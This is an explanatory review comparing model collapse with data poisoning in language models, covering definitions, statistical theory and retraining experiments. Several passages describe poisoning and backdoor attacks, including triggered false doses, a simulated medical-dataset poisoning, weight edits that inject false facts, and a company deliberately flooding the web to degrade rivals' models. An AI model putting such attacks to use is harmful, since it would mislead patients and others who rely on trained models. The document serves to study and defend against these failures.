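# Model collapse and data poisoning: two ways training data degrades models

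## What model collapse and data poisoning are

Model collapse and data poisoning are two ways training data can damage a machine-learning model. In model collapse, generative models, which write text or make images, progressively lose information about the real world as they learn from the output of earlier models over repeated rounds of training. Data poisoning is an attack in which someone inserts or alters training examples so that the resulting model fails or misbehaves. Researchers have studied poisoning for longer. Security researchers first examined it in support vector machines, a kind of classifier that predates today's large neural networks, according to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026). The earliest study of collapse in that overview dates from 2023.

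Model collapse and data poisoning are easy to confuse because both make a model give bad answers because of bad training data. A model that answers questions about medicines could suffer from either. With model collapse, it might gradually stop mentioning a rarely prescribed drug over several rounds of retraining. With data poisoning, it might still cover every drug in the catalogue but give the wrong dose for one of them, because someone planted that dose in its training data.

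### How data reaches a language model

Developers of a large language model usually begin with a web crawl, in which a program follows links and copies billions of public pages. They filter out duplicates, spam and other unwanted pages, and often add books, computer code or licensed archives. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across the whole collection. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a much smaller set of chosen material, such as sample conversations and people's ratings of competing answers. The pretraining collection is far too large for anyone to read. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give its size as 1.4 trillion tokens for Meta's first Llama model and 15 trillion for Llama 3.

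Generated data, meaning text or images that a model produced, gets into training data both by accident and by choice. It gets in by accident when crawlers copy machine-written web pages along with everything else, or when institutional archives that contain it are used for training. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (He, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could happen in a hospital. A patient has a small pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which is hard to see on the scan. An AI system misses it and drafts a plausible report with no acute findings. The report stays in the patient's record, the record later becomes training data, and the next system learns that scans of this kind are normal.

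Other developers deliberately generate training text with models. Wang (2025), in *Lecture 10 Data Poisoning (Part 2) and Model Collapse*, gives the usual reasons: such text avoids some privacy concerns, is unlimited in quantity, and can supply good examples in niche areas where human writing is scarce. Developers may have a model rephrase web pages for pretraining, or write instructions and answers for fine-tuning.

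Malicious data can enter at the same points. An attacker can publish or edit a web page before the crawler collects it, contribute to a dataset that volunteers compile, or tamper with the examples and ratings that developers use in fine-tuning. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency, the FBI and other US, Australian, New Zealand and UK agencies, warns users of web-scale datasets not to assume that the data is clean, accurate or free of malicious content. A filter can remove only the bad data it can detect, and a fluent page about medicines with one wrong number looks much like a correct one.

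### Model collapse

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) gives the definition that most later work starts from. It defines model collapse as a degenerative process across generations of generative models, in which the data one generation produces pollutes the training set of the next, which then models reality inaccurately. A generation is one round of training a model and using its output as training data for its successor. Errors build up because each generation learns from a finite sample with imperfect methods, and its successor inherits the errors.

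Shumailov and colleagues distinguish two phases of model collapse. In early collapse, the model begins to lose the rare cases in the tails of the distribution. In late collapse, it converges on a distribution that bears little resemblance to the original and often has far less variety.

For the medicines model, early collapse would be nearly invisible. Suppose one question in 100,000 concerns a certain antidote. If the model forgets the antidote, its overall share of correct answers falls by only a thousandth of a percentage point, but anyone who needs the antidote gets no help. Schaeffer and colleagues call the two measurements population risk and tail risk. Population risk is the expected error over all real data, E[ℓ(f(x))], where x is an example from the real distribution, f is the model and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong output. Tail risk is the same expectation over improbable examples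 only, and it can rise while population risk hardly changes. The damage would be obvious by late collapse, when the model might recommend the same few common painkillers whatever the question.

He et al. produced something close to this example. They fine-tuned a language model with eight billion parameters on 1,000 notes about glaucoma patients and had it write new notes. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on only the generated notes, and repeated the process for four generations. Without any attacker involved, the names of glaucoma drugs such as timolol, brimonidine and latanoprost gradually disappeared, and terms for medication and procedures became 69.1% rarer. The test was harsh, however, because no human-written notes were added back to the training data. Schaeffer et al. consider it unrealistic that large developers would replace all their real data in this way.

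Researchers do not all mean the same thing by the term. Schaeffer and colleagues went through 28 papers by hand and found eight definitions in use:

- Three concern the error on real data, which may rise catastrophically, rise at all, or grow without limit over the generations.
- Four concern the shape of what the model has learned: its variety shrinks towards zero, whole clusters of real cases vanish or blur together, the tail disappears, or invented material appears that the real data would never contain.
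- One concerns scale, and counts it as collapse when extra training data stops bringing the improvement that real data would have brought.

Whether a result counts as collapse depends on the definition. In 2023 Alemohammad and colleagues trained image generators in a loop and saw the error double by the fifth round and then level off, which they counted as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), took the same curve as evidence that collapse does not happen when generated data accumulates alongside the real data. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the first team was asking whether the error had risen, while the second was asking whether it would keep rising forever.

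If model collapse is a process over generations, a single round of training on generated data is not collapse. Distillation, for example, trains a "student" model to imitate the output of a "teacher". In subliminal learning, the student picks up a trait of the teacher from generated data that has nothing to do with that trait. Xie and Hu distinguish this effect from collapse partly because it concerns a single round of distillation, whereas collapse unfolds over many. Training only on generated data need not cause collapse either. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from one another, and includes a model that trains exclusively on another model's output without collapsing, because that other model draws only on stable sources. In this analysis, collapse depends on contamination from unstable sources.

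One round can still do harm. In another experiment, on 790 hospital notes, He and colleagues counted 656 distinct medical terms in the authentic text, 464 in the first generated set and 222 in the fourth. Nearly half of the total loss occurred in the first step. The term "model collapse" also has a wider usage that does not require repetition. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports a theoretical result called "strong model collapse", in which a synthetic share as small as 0.1% is enough to stop a model from improving with more data. This result concerns the value of a mixed dataset and could hold in the first generation. The narrower definition is more useful for a comparison with poisoning because it requires a feedback loop, which poisoning does not.

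### Data poisoning

Attackers who poison training data may have different goals. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks on AI systems by the property they violate. An attack on availability makes the system useless in general. For example, someone might feed the medicines model so much corrupted text that its answers become unreliable on every subject. An attack on integrity leaves the system running but makes it produce wrong output of the attacker's choosing. The taxonomy classes targeted poisoning and backdoor poisoning as integrity attacks.

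The single false dose is a targeted attack. The model answers everything else correctly, so ordinary quality checks are likely to miss the problem. A backdoor is even harder to detect, because the planted behaviour appears only when the input contains a trigger, a cue the attacker has chosen. The model would give the right dose to nearly everyone, including the people who test it, but ten times that dose whenever a question contained a particular odd phrase. Xie and Hu mention a well-known case from computer vision, in which a backdoor makes an image classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign.

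*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary on AHRQ PSNet, a US health agency's patient-safety site, describes a simulated attack. Alber, Yang and colleagues implanted false medical information in a popular training dataset for language models and found that even a small amount could result in a harmful model.

Wrong data counts as poisoned only if somebody meant it to mislead. A pharmacist who types 50 mg instead of 5 mg on a public help page has made an honest error, and so has the publisher of a leaflet that went out of date. The NSA's guidance uses "poisoned" to mean "maliciously modified" and treats unintentional inaccuracy separately. Vassilev and colleagues likewise exclude from their taxonomy flaws, such as inaccuracy, that cause failures without an adversary.

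### Who made the data, and whether anyone meant harm

The origin of training data and the purpose behind it vary independently, which gives four combinations. Discussions of "polluted" data often conflate origin with purpose.

| | Nobody meant harm | Someone meant harm |
|---|---|---|
| **A person wrote the data** | A pharmacist mistypes a dose. This is honest error, neither collapse nor poisoning. | An attacker writes web pages that give a false dose. This is poisoning. |
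| **A model produced the data** | An assistant's answers enter the next training set. This becomes collapse if the loop repeats and rare drugs drop out. | An attacker has a model write thousands of pages with the false dose. This is poisoning, and it can also feed a collapse. |

Poisoning fills the table's right-hand column, whether a person or a model wrote the data. Collapse belongs to the bottom row, but most data in that row never leads to collapse. For example, a developer who generates practice questions once, checks them and mixes them with human writing has not started a loop. Generated data leads to collapse through repeated rounds of generation and training, which the table cannot show.

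### Where researchers have drawn the line

The supplement to Shumailov and colleagues' *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* calls poisoning and catastrophic forgetting (a model's loss of old skills while it learns new ones) the "two closest concepts" to model collapse in the existing literature. It says neither can fully explain collapse because "the setting is fundamentally different". Collapse differs from catastrophic forgetting, according to the supplement, because the new data comes from successive generations of models. The supplement describes poisoning attacks as material that someone crafts and inserts during training to degrade the model, sometimes with triggers, but it doesn't state how collapse differs from them. The difference seems to be that a poisoner composes the harmful examples, whereas in collapse they are ordinary model outputs.

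In the main paper, Shumailov and colleagues use the word "poisoning" more loosely. The caption of the opening figure describes the model as becoming "poisoned with its own projection of reality", although no attacker is involved. In the discussion, they also say that long-term poisoning attacks on language models are nothing new. Their examples are click farms, content farms and troll farms, whose workers they liken to human "language models" with the job of misleading social networks and search algorithms. Google responded by downgrading farmed articles, and DuckDuckGo removed them. Shumailov and colleagues argue that language models allow such poisoning to happen on a larger scale because they automate it.

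These passages use "poisoning" in two senses. In the caption it means contamination, and that word could replace it without changing the argument. The farms are harder to classify because the people who ran them did intend to deceive. But they were targeting search rankings and social-media feeds, and few of them can have intended to harm a language model that later trained on their articles.

Xie and Hu distinguish poisoning from collapse more explicitly, by cause and by the kinds of model affected. In poisoning, an attacker crafts malicious samples to compromise a model, while collapse "generally" arises from natural drift in the data. Poisoning affects both generative models and discriminative ones, which sort or label inputs, while collapse "primarily" affects generative models.

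The range of models each problem affects does little to distinguish them. Xie and Hu's own table of representative studies includes one on regression, which predicts numbers rather than generating text. A classifier could presumably enter a similar loop if developers let it label its successor's training examples. The distinction also doesn't matter for language models, which are exposed to both problems.

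Intent is the stronger criterion and gives the right answer in most cases, but it can't be determined from the text of a training example alone. Suppose a training set contains two identical lines that both state 50 mg for a drug whose proper dose is 5 mg. A pharmacist mistyped one, and an attacker planted the other. Intent determines what each event should be called, but the model learns the same wrong dose from either line.

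Poisoning also requires a fairly specific intent to change how the trained model behaves, and general malice is neither necessary nor sufficient. Alber, Yang and colleagues did not want to hurt patients, but their work was still poisoning because they changed the data to make a model fail. The content farms had bad intentions, but they were not trying to change how a model behaves, so they were not poisoning data.

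An attacker can pursue this aim without poisoning any data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes how researchers injected false biomedical facts into a model by altering 1.1% of its weights, the internal numbers set during training, while its performance on other biomedical tasks held up. A user would see the same false dose, but the training data would be unaltered, so NIST's taxonomy lists model poisoning separately from data poisoning.

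Model collapse can also produce errors that look like poisoning. In Shumailov and colleagues' language-model experiments, later generations accumulated errors and produced some text that the original model would never have produced. After many such generations, a medicines model could therefore state a false dose that nobody had planted or even written down.

The most serious difficulty is that collapse can be intentional. Suppose a company floods the web with chatbot-written pages about common medicines, hoping that its competitors' models will train on these pages, and on one another's output, until they forget the rare medicines. Under Xie and Hu's criterion, this would count as poisoning, which is correct but doesn't explain why the models forgot the rare medicines. A description of such a case has to address separately whether someone arranged the data to cause the failure and whether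 the failure grew through repeated training on generated output, both of which are true here.

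## What theory says about compounding errors and chosen data

Theories of model collapse describe how small, unplanned errors compound over many rounds of training, while theories of data poisoning describe how much damage an adversary's chosen examples can do, usually in a single round. Most results are for very simple models, such as a bell curve or a straight-line fit, because these can be analyzed exactly. The results show what can go wrong and why, but they do not predict how far a particular language model will degrade.

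### Three sources of error

Shumailov and colleagues trace collapse to three kinds of error. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025), which repeats their experimental set-up, lists them as statistical approximation error, functional expressivity error and functional approximation error.

Statistical approximation error arises because a model learns from a finite sample, in which some cases appear too often, too rarely or never by chance. The error would vanish if the sample were infinite.

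Functional expressivity error occurs when a model is too limited to represent the real data. Suppose the data form two separate clusters, centred on −4 and 4, each with a variance of 1, and the model can only fit a single bell curve. The best fit is a wide curve centred on 0, which places about 37% of its output between −2 and 2, where only about 2% of the real data lie. More data would not correct this mismatch, and the next model, trained on this output, would reproduce the excess of values near 0.

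Functional approximation error comes from imperfect learning. The training procedure may not find the best model available, or it may be consistently biased. Many procedures, for example, include a penalty that favours simple solutions. The supplement to Shumailov and colleagues' paper analyses a training loop with such a penalty and unlimited samples, which removes random sampling error. The estimate still loses detail over the generations because the penalty keeps shrinking the weaker components of the distribution relative to the stronger ones, until few components are left to describe the data.

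In a real model, all three errors act together. The finite-sample error is the easiest to isolate, and it is enough to cause collapse by itself.

### How a rare case disappears

An event with a probability of 0.001, such as a question about a rarely used antidote, should appear once on average in a sample of 1,000 examples. The chance that it never appears is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If the next model reproduces the frequencies in this sample, it gives the missing event a probability of zero, and no later generation can recover it.

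If the event survives the first round, it faces a similar risk in the next. The chance that it has disappeared is about 53% after two rounds and about 84% after ten. This loss doesn't show up in its average share over many runs of the loop, which stays at 0.001 because the event has become about six times as common in the few runs where it survives ten rounds.

The risk of losing an event in one round depends on the expected number of copies in the dataset, and hardly at all on the dataset's size. For an event of probability p and a sample of D examples, the chance of a complete miss is (1 − p)^D, which is close to e^(−pD). With one expected copy, the chance is 37% whether D is a thousand or a trillion. With ten, it is less than one in 20,000. A bigger dataset therefore protects more of the tail, but never all of it. Shumailov and colleagues' supplement illustrates this with two distributions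 that have very different tails. After resampling, events with a probability below roughly one divided by the sample size drop out of both, and the two samples look the same, so it is no longer possible to tell which tail was the real one.

Schaeffer and colleagues use the same resampling model to calculate how long total collapse would take, when only one outcome is left. The expected number of rounds is proportional to the sample size multiplied by the entropy of the original distribution, a measure of its variety. They combine this with an estimate of about a quadrillion tokens of public text and conclude that developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. This result makes early collapse the more realistic concern, and it is compatible with the 37% calculation because the rarest cases can disappear in the first round while the common ones last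 almost indefinitely.

A model that only copies frequencies is cruder than a language model, which gives some probability to sentences it has never seen. A language model might still produce the name of a missing antidote by chance, but it would be unlikely to connect the name with the right poison.

### Why the average run misleads

A Gaussian distribution (the usual bell curve) can keep producing tail values however few were in the data it was fitted to, but it can also become narrower. Suppose a loop starts with a Gaussian of variance 1. Each round draws 100 values from the current curve and uses their estimated mean and variance to define the next one. The variance formula divides by 99, the standard correction that makes the estimate right on average, so the expected variance stays at 1 after any number of rounds.

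The typical variance shrinks over repeated rounds. With 100 samples, each round's estimate of the variance is commonly about 14% too high or too low. A rise of 14% followed by a fall of 14% gives 1.14 × 0.86, or 0.98, so a pair of opposite errors lowers the variance by 2%, or about 1% a round. After 100 rounds, the typical variance has fallen from 1 to about 0.36. Runs differ widely, however, and the average stays at 1 because the variance ends above its starting value in roughly one run in four.

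*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) proves the general form of this for a Gaussian whose mean is known. After T rounds with n samples each, the expected squared error of the fitted variance is [(1 + 2/n)^T − 1]σ⁴, where σ² is the true variance. As T grows, this error grows without limit, while the probability that the fitted variance is below any given positive value approaches 1. With n and T both at 100 and σ² at 1, the expected squared error is about 6.2, although the typical fitted Gaussian has lost nearly two thirds of its variance. A developer trains only one sequence of models, so the typical result is more relevant than the average. *Context Collapse* argues on similar grounds that results about what almost surely happens are more informative than results about expected values.

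The centre of the curve also moves. Each round shifts it in a random direction by about a tenth of the current standard deviation, and the next round starts from the new position. Shumailov and colleagues proved that the expected distance between the fitted curve and the original grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues show that this growth comes from the moving centre. The curve also narrows and loses its tails, but this adds only a limited amount to the distance.

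More data in each round slows both effects. For a loop that estimates only the mean, with the variance fixed at 1, Xu and colleagues give the expected squared error as 1/n, where n is the size of the real sample, plus 1 over the sample size of each later round. If every round uses n samples, the error grows without limit. If the generated sample doubles each time, the error never exceeds 2/n, twice the error of training on the real data alone. Shumailov and colleagues had found that, for the Gaussian, sample sizes must grow faster than linearly with the number of rounds to keep the error bounded. Xu and colleagues extend this to a broad class of models and add that biased learning requires still faster growth. Even a small bias matters. If the variance formula in the example divided by 100 instead of 99, the typical variance after 100 rounds would be about 0.13 instead of 0.36.

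### What one chosen point can do

Robust statistics, the study of estimates that withstand bad data, usually represents poisoning with a contamination model. The training distribution is (1 − ε)P + εQ, where P is the distribution of real data, Q is the distribution of poisoned data and ε is the poisoned share. An adversary can choose any Q, with full knowledge of P and the learning method. In the theory of model collapse, by contrast, the bad data always come from a model trained to imitate P.

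Suppose 100 clean points have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and an attacker adds one point at 50. The mean of the 101 points is 50/101, or about 0.5. In the Gaussian loop, chance alone would take about 25 rounds to move the mean that far, in either direction. The attacker does it in one round and chooses the direction. A point at 5,000 would move the mean by about 50, and there is no limit to how far one point can move it.

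The same point at 50 raises the fitted variance from 1 to about 26. This single poisoned example makes the curve far wider, while repeated training on generated data typically makes it narrower. Someone who checked only for shrinking variety would consider the poisoned model healthy, or even improved.

The median, the middle value when the points are in order, moves by only about 0.01. It depends on how many points lie on each side, not how far away they are, so an attacker would need to control nearly half the data to push it arbitrarily far. The damage therefore depends on the learning method as well as the poison. This example makes the median look more effective than it should, though, because the bad point is so conspicuous. A rule that trimmed extreme values would not remove a fluent web page that gives a false dose.

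Random sampling error shrinks as the dataset grows, but the shift in the mean caused by poisoned data does not if the poisoned share stays fixed. Placing 1% of the data at 50 moves the mean by 0.5, whether the dataset has a thousand points or a billion. A single poisoned point shifts the mean less as clean data are added, unless the attacker can place it further out. Experiments on language models have found that attacks need a nearly constant number of poisoned examples, which this simple model gives no reason to expect.

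### Keeping the old data

The resampling and Gaussian calculations assume that each round's generated data replace all earlier data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* compares replacing data with accumulating it in linear regression, where a model predicts a number y from d input values. The true relation is y = x·w* + noise, where w* is a list of fixed weights and the noise has variance σ². The first model learns from T real examples. It then labels the same inputs with its own predictions plus fresh noise, and those labels train the next model.

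Under replacement, the expected test error after n rounds is

σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n,

a formula due to earlier work by Dohmatob and colleagues. Under accumulation it is

σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

and the sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. By round i, the newest batch makes up only 1/i of the pool. Its noise shifts the fitted weights by 1/i as much as it would alone, and squaring that shift gives 1/i². The errors still accumulate, but each adds so much less than the last that the total stays finite.

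For example, the table below gives the errors with 10 inputs, 111 examples per round and a noise variance of 1. The last column shows what the error would be if every batch were fresh real data.

| Rounds | Replacement | Accumulation | All real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.15 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.16 | 0.0009 |

Keeping the earlier data, including the original real batch, bounds the error, even though that batch makes up only 1% of the pool by round 100. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also consider an intermediate case in which the dataset grows at the same rate but consists entirely of the latest model's output. The error then grows with the logarithm of n, slowly but without limit, so a larger dataset alone is not enough to bound it.

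The regression is a favourable case because the model can represent the true relation exactly and its estimates are unbiased, so two of Shumailov and colleagues' three sources of error are absent. Xu and colleagues report that Dey and Donoho have since extended the result to exponential families, a broad group of common distributions that includes the Gaussian. This is still far from a proof about large neural networks.

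### Strong model collapse

The accumulation bound seems to conflict with a result from some of the researchers who developed the regression framework it uses. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) shows that a regression trained on a mixture of real and synthetic data stops improving as the dataset grows, unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. The paper gives 1% as an example of a harmful share, but under its formula any fixed share above zero is harmful.

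In their set-up, real labels follow one list of weights and synthetic labels follow another. The average squared difference between the two sets of labels, apart from noise, is c², so a small c² means good synthetic data. With n examples in total, many more than the d inputs, and a synthetic share p₂, the test error is approximately

σ²d/n + p₂²c².

The sampling term, σ²d/n, falls as data accumulate. The mismatch term, p₂²c², does not contain n and so never falls.

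How much this matters depends on the amount of data. With 100 inputs, σ² and c² both equal to 1, and 1% of the data synthetic, the error at 10,000 examples rises negligibly, from 0.0100 to 0.0101. At a million examples it doubles, from 0.0001 to 0.0002. At 100 million it is about 100 times the error with real data alone, but still only about 0.0001. "Collapse" here means that adding data no longer reduces the error, not that the model has become useless.

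Giving the synthetic examples less weight does not solve the problem. Dohmatob and colleagues find that the best weight approaches zero as the dataset grows, so the developer would do best to ignore the synthetic data. They also find that larger models generally degrade more when the synthetic data are poor, but this tendency can reverse once a model has more parameters than there are training examples.

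### Why both results can be true

Gerstgrasser and colleagues define collapse as error that grows without limit, while Dohmatob and colleagues define it as extra data no longer helping. In the table above, the error under accumulation levels off at about 0.16, so there is no collapse by the first definition. There is collapse by the second, because a pool of 100 batches gives a larger error than the first real batch alone, and about 180 times the error of 100 real batches.

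Schaeffer and colleagues checked the same regression against each of their eight definitions. Accumulation counts as collapse under two of them, any increase in error and a change in the scaling law. Replacement counts under those two and two more, catastrophic growth in error and unlimited growth in error. Neither causes a loss of variance or of the tail, because the loop adds noise of the same size every time. The regression therefore cannot show whether accumulation would save the rare antidote. Schaeffer and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, nobody had linked how data propagate to any definition of collapse not based on average error.

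The definitions explain most of the disagreement, but the two set-ups also differ. Gerstgrasser and colleagues follow a chain of models, each of which adds its output to the training data. Dohmatob and colleagues' main result concerns one round of training on a fixed mixture of real and synthetic data, and they count as synthetic "any training data from a distribution which deviates from the distribution of real data". That definition would cover labels written by a careless or malicious person as well as a model's output.

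That makes strong model collapse, despite its name, close to the contamination model. One point in 101, at a distance of 50, moved the mean by 50/101. The squared error from that shift is p²c², where p = 1/101 and c = 50, which is the same expression as the mismatch term. The important difference is that Dohmatob and colleagues draw the mismatch at random, whereas an attacker would make it as large as possible or aim it at the one input that matters. An attacker could therefore do more damage than their result shows with the same share of the data.

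### When fresh real data keep arriving

Neither set-up closely resembles the web, where people keep adding new writing. Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, study a loop they call contaminated recursive training. Each round adds a batch of new real data and a batch from the latest model to a pool from which nothing is deleted. The next model trains on the whole pool, with no labels to distinguish real examples from generated ones. The real-data fraction α is the share of each round's additions that is real.

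The result also depends on a baseline rate p, which describes how fast the same kind of model learns from purely real data. With n real examples, its distance from the true distribution is at most a constant times n^(−p). Wang and colleagues prove that after t rounds of the contaminated loop the distance is at most a constant times

t^(−min(p, α)),

with an additional factor of log t when p and α are equal. The model converges on the true distribution for any α above zero. If α is larger than p, contamination does not slow the rate at all. If α is smaller, the supply of real data sets the pace.

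The theorem assumes that the baseline rate holds across a whole family of distributions that includes their mixtures. It also assumes that the measure of distance is convex, so a mixture's distance from the truth is at most the average distance of its parts. In a rough version of the argument, a new model's distance from the truth is about that of its training pool plus a learning error of about t^(−p). Real data add nothing to the pool's distance, so that distance is at most (1 − α) times the average distance of all the earlier models. If those distances have been falling as t^(−α), their average is about t^(−α)/(1 − α), and multiplying by (1 − α) gives t^(−α) again, which is the rate at which new real data dilute the old errors in the pool.

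The bound can shrink very slowly. If p is 0.5, halving the bound takes four times as many rounds when α is 0.6, and 1,024 times as many when α is 0.1. That guarantee would be of little use to a developer who retrains once a year, although it is an upper limit and an actual loop might do better.

The synthetic share in this loop never shrinks to zero, and Dohmatob and colleagues found that error levels off under that condition. The results are compatible because they hold the quality of the synthetic data fixed, while here it improves as the model does. They find a similar recovery when a model retrains repeatedly on a mixture of real data and its own latest output. The mismatch term then shrinks by a factor of p₂² each round, and larger datasets help again. In their simulations, however, this procedure did worse than training on the real portion alone. When real data become very scarce, the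 error again rises with every round.

Converging on the true distribution also requires unbiased real data. Wang and colleagues consider successive batches of real data drawn from a fixed biased distribution, such as a health archive that under-represents some group of patients. They show that the loop then converges on the biased distribution instead of the true one, at the same rate as before. If successive batches become steadily less biased, the early bias need not persist.

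The corollary suggests how a persistent poisoner would affect training. This is an inference, because Wang and colleagues were writing about sampling bias and their analysis doesn't include an attacker. Suppose that in every round 0.1% of the supposedly real pages about medicines give the same false dose. The real stream is then a fixed mixture of honest and poisoned pages, and the loop would converge on that mixture, so the false dose would persist. A larger α, which protects against collapse, would only bring the model to the poisoned mixture sooner, because the poison is in the data trusted as real. If the attacker stopped after a few rounds, later honest batches would dilute the false pages.

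This inference has two limits. The corollary covers only an attacker who keeps to one fixed mixture, but a real attacker might adapt to each new model. It also measures distance over the whole distribution. With a poison share of 0.1%, the mixture is within 0.001 of the truth in total variation distance, a common measure, but it may still include the wrong dose for every patient who takes a particular drug.

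### When the bad examples can only be the model's own

*Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) compares self-generated and arbitrary errors more abstractly, building on a game that Kleinberg and Mullainathan introduced in 2024. An adversary secretly picks a "language", an infinite set of valid strings, from a class of languages known to the generator. In each round, the adversary reveals one valid string and the generator responds with a string of its own. The generator wins if, from some point on, every string it produces is valid and new.

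In the replay version, the adversary may also show the generator any of its own earlier outputs, including invalid ones, any number of times and without marking them as such. It cannot make up an invalid string that the generator never produced.

Racca and colleagues show that the generator cannot defend itself simply by ignoring every example that matches its earlier output. If it keeps producing new strings and the adversary keeps feeding them back, it discards every example it receives and learns nothing more about the language. If it happens to produce a valid string early, it can no longer use a genuine appearance of that string as evidence. Their solution for the simplest case is to restrict what the generator produces at the start, so that the adversary has little to replay and must reveal real examples.

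Whether a guarantee still holds depends on its strength and on the size of the class of languages. Uniform generation requires the generator to succeed after a certain number of distinct examples, which is the same for every language in the class. In non-uniform generation that number may depend on the language, and in generation in the limit the point of success may also depend on the order of the examples. In proper generation, the generator must name a whole language from the class, containing only valid strings, instead of producing single strings. The adversary may then replay any string from a language the generator has named. This resembles releasing a model that anyone can use to produce text.

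| Guarantee | Finite class | Countable class | Any class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | survives | survives | survives |
| Non-uniform | survives | can fail | can fail |
| In the limit | survives | survives | can fail |
| Proper, in the limit | can fail | can fail | can fail |

A countable class is one whose languages can be put in a numbered list, possibly an infinite one. "Survives" means that whatever was possible without replay is still possible with it. "Can fail" means that Racca and colleagues constructed at least one class for which this is not true. Replay also does not increase the number of examples needed for uniform generation.

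In earlier work on the same game, the adversary could insert any invalid strings, but only finitely many. A replay adversary can insert infinitely many, but only ones the generator has already produced, so neither adversary is strictly stronger than the other. Other researchers have since studied arbitrary contamination that never ends. Racca and colleagues point out that in their replay game, the generator's behaviour determines the rate of contamination. A generator that makes no mistakes gives the adversary nothing false to replay, and one that has made a few can stop making more. This control doesn't help against a poisoner, who can insert false data that no model has ever produced.

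The game leaves out much of what people mean by collapse. Its rules don't reward variety, so a generator can win by producing endless valid new strings about aspirin without ever mentioning the antidote. Replay therefore represents the spread of invented material through a feedback loop, but not the loss of the tail. Its adversary is also more hostile than an ordinary web crawl, which picks up model output but isn't designed to mislead anyone. An adversary that deliberately feeds back a model's worst outputs is closer to an attacker who republishes a chatbot's mistakes, and who can poison the next model without writing a false sentence.

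## Training experiments with models' own output

To check for collapse, researchers train successive models on the output of earlier ones and test each model on real data. The results depend on what they measure and on details that the theory mostly leaves out, such as how they sample text from the models.

### The OPT-125m experiment

In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues published the best-known experiment on language models. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million parameters, on a collection of Wikipedia articles called wikitext2. They measured the model's perplexity, which is lower the better it predicts a text. A perplexity of 34 means that the model's uncertainty about the next token is, on average, equivalent to a choice among 34 equally likely tokens. OPT-125m had a perplexity of 115 on the test articles before fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on real articles.

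Shumailov and colleagues made each new training set by cutting the original articles into blocks of 64 tokens and having the model continue each block for another 64. They used five-way beam search, which tracks the five most probable continuations at each step instead of picking tokens at random. The continuations made up a dataset of the same size as the original, and the next model trained on them. The researchers repeated this process for nine generations and ran each version of the experiment five times. Since the prompts always came from the original articles, the generated text still depended partly on them, even in the runs that trained on no original text.

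One version kept no original data, and each model made five passes over its training set. Perplexity on real articles worsened by 20 to 28 points but stayed well below 115, so the models still learned part of the task from generated text. The other version added a random 10% of the original data in every generation, and the models made ten passes. Performance degraded only slightly. The real data probably helped, but it's unclear how much because the number of passes also differed.

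Shumailov and colleagues scored the generated passages with the first model. Over the generations, more of the passages were highly predictable, but a few were so improbable that the first model would never have written them. Given a prompt about the design of English church towers, the first model continued with a muddled passage about Revival architecture, the fifth generation with a long list of languages, and the ninth with a list of jackrabbits whose tails were different colours.

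Small language models often repeat themselves, which might have explained the whole result. Shumailov and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a penalty on repetition, and perplexity doubled. The penalty had made the models produce less suitable wording, which the next models were then trained on. Suppressing repetition evidently doesn't prevent collapse. But because the penalty also damaged the data, the test doesn't measure how much harm the repetition had done.

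### Replacing the old data or keeping it

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* proved that accumulation bounds the error in linear regression and also compared accumulation with replacement in neural networks. Gerstgrasser and colleagues pretrained small language models on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of stories at a kindergarten reading level. In each round, the latest model wrote a new dataset of the same size, and a fresh model trained either on that dataset alone (replacement) or on all the datasets so far (accumulation).

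The table gives the loss on held-out stories. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better. Temperature controls how closely sampling follows the model's probabilities. At 1.0 it follows them exactly, and at 0.3 it strongly favours the most likely tokens.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 4, accumulation | Round 4, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 type, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 |
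| The same, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 |
| Llama 2 type, 12 million | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 |
| Llama 2 type, 42 million | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 |
| Llama 2 type, 126 million | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 |

Replacement made every model worse, while accumulation made every model slightly better. With replacement at the low sampling temperature, the loss had reached 9.85 by the tenth round, which raises perplexity from about 6 to about 19,000. Low-temperature sampling favours likely tokens, as does the beam search in the OPT-125m experiment, and this removes part of the distribution's tail in every round.

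Accumulation also gives later models more text. To check whether the extra text explained the benefit, Gerstgrasser and colleagues instead replaced the data each round with a generated dataset that grew at the same rate. The smallest model's loss still rose, to 2.18 by round 4, so the older data must have mattered.

Training repeatedly on the original stories helped more than adding generated ones. In a smaller test on a fifth of the stories, one pass over the original text gave a loss of 2.56, and accumulation lowered it to 2.28 by the fourth round. Three passes over the original text alone gave a loss of 1.99, with less training in total. The improvement under accumulation therefore does not mean that the generated stories taught the models anything new.

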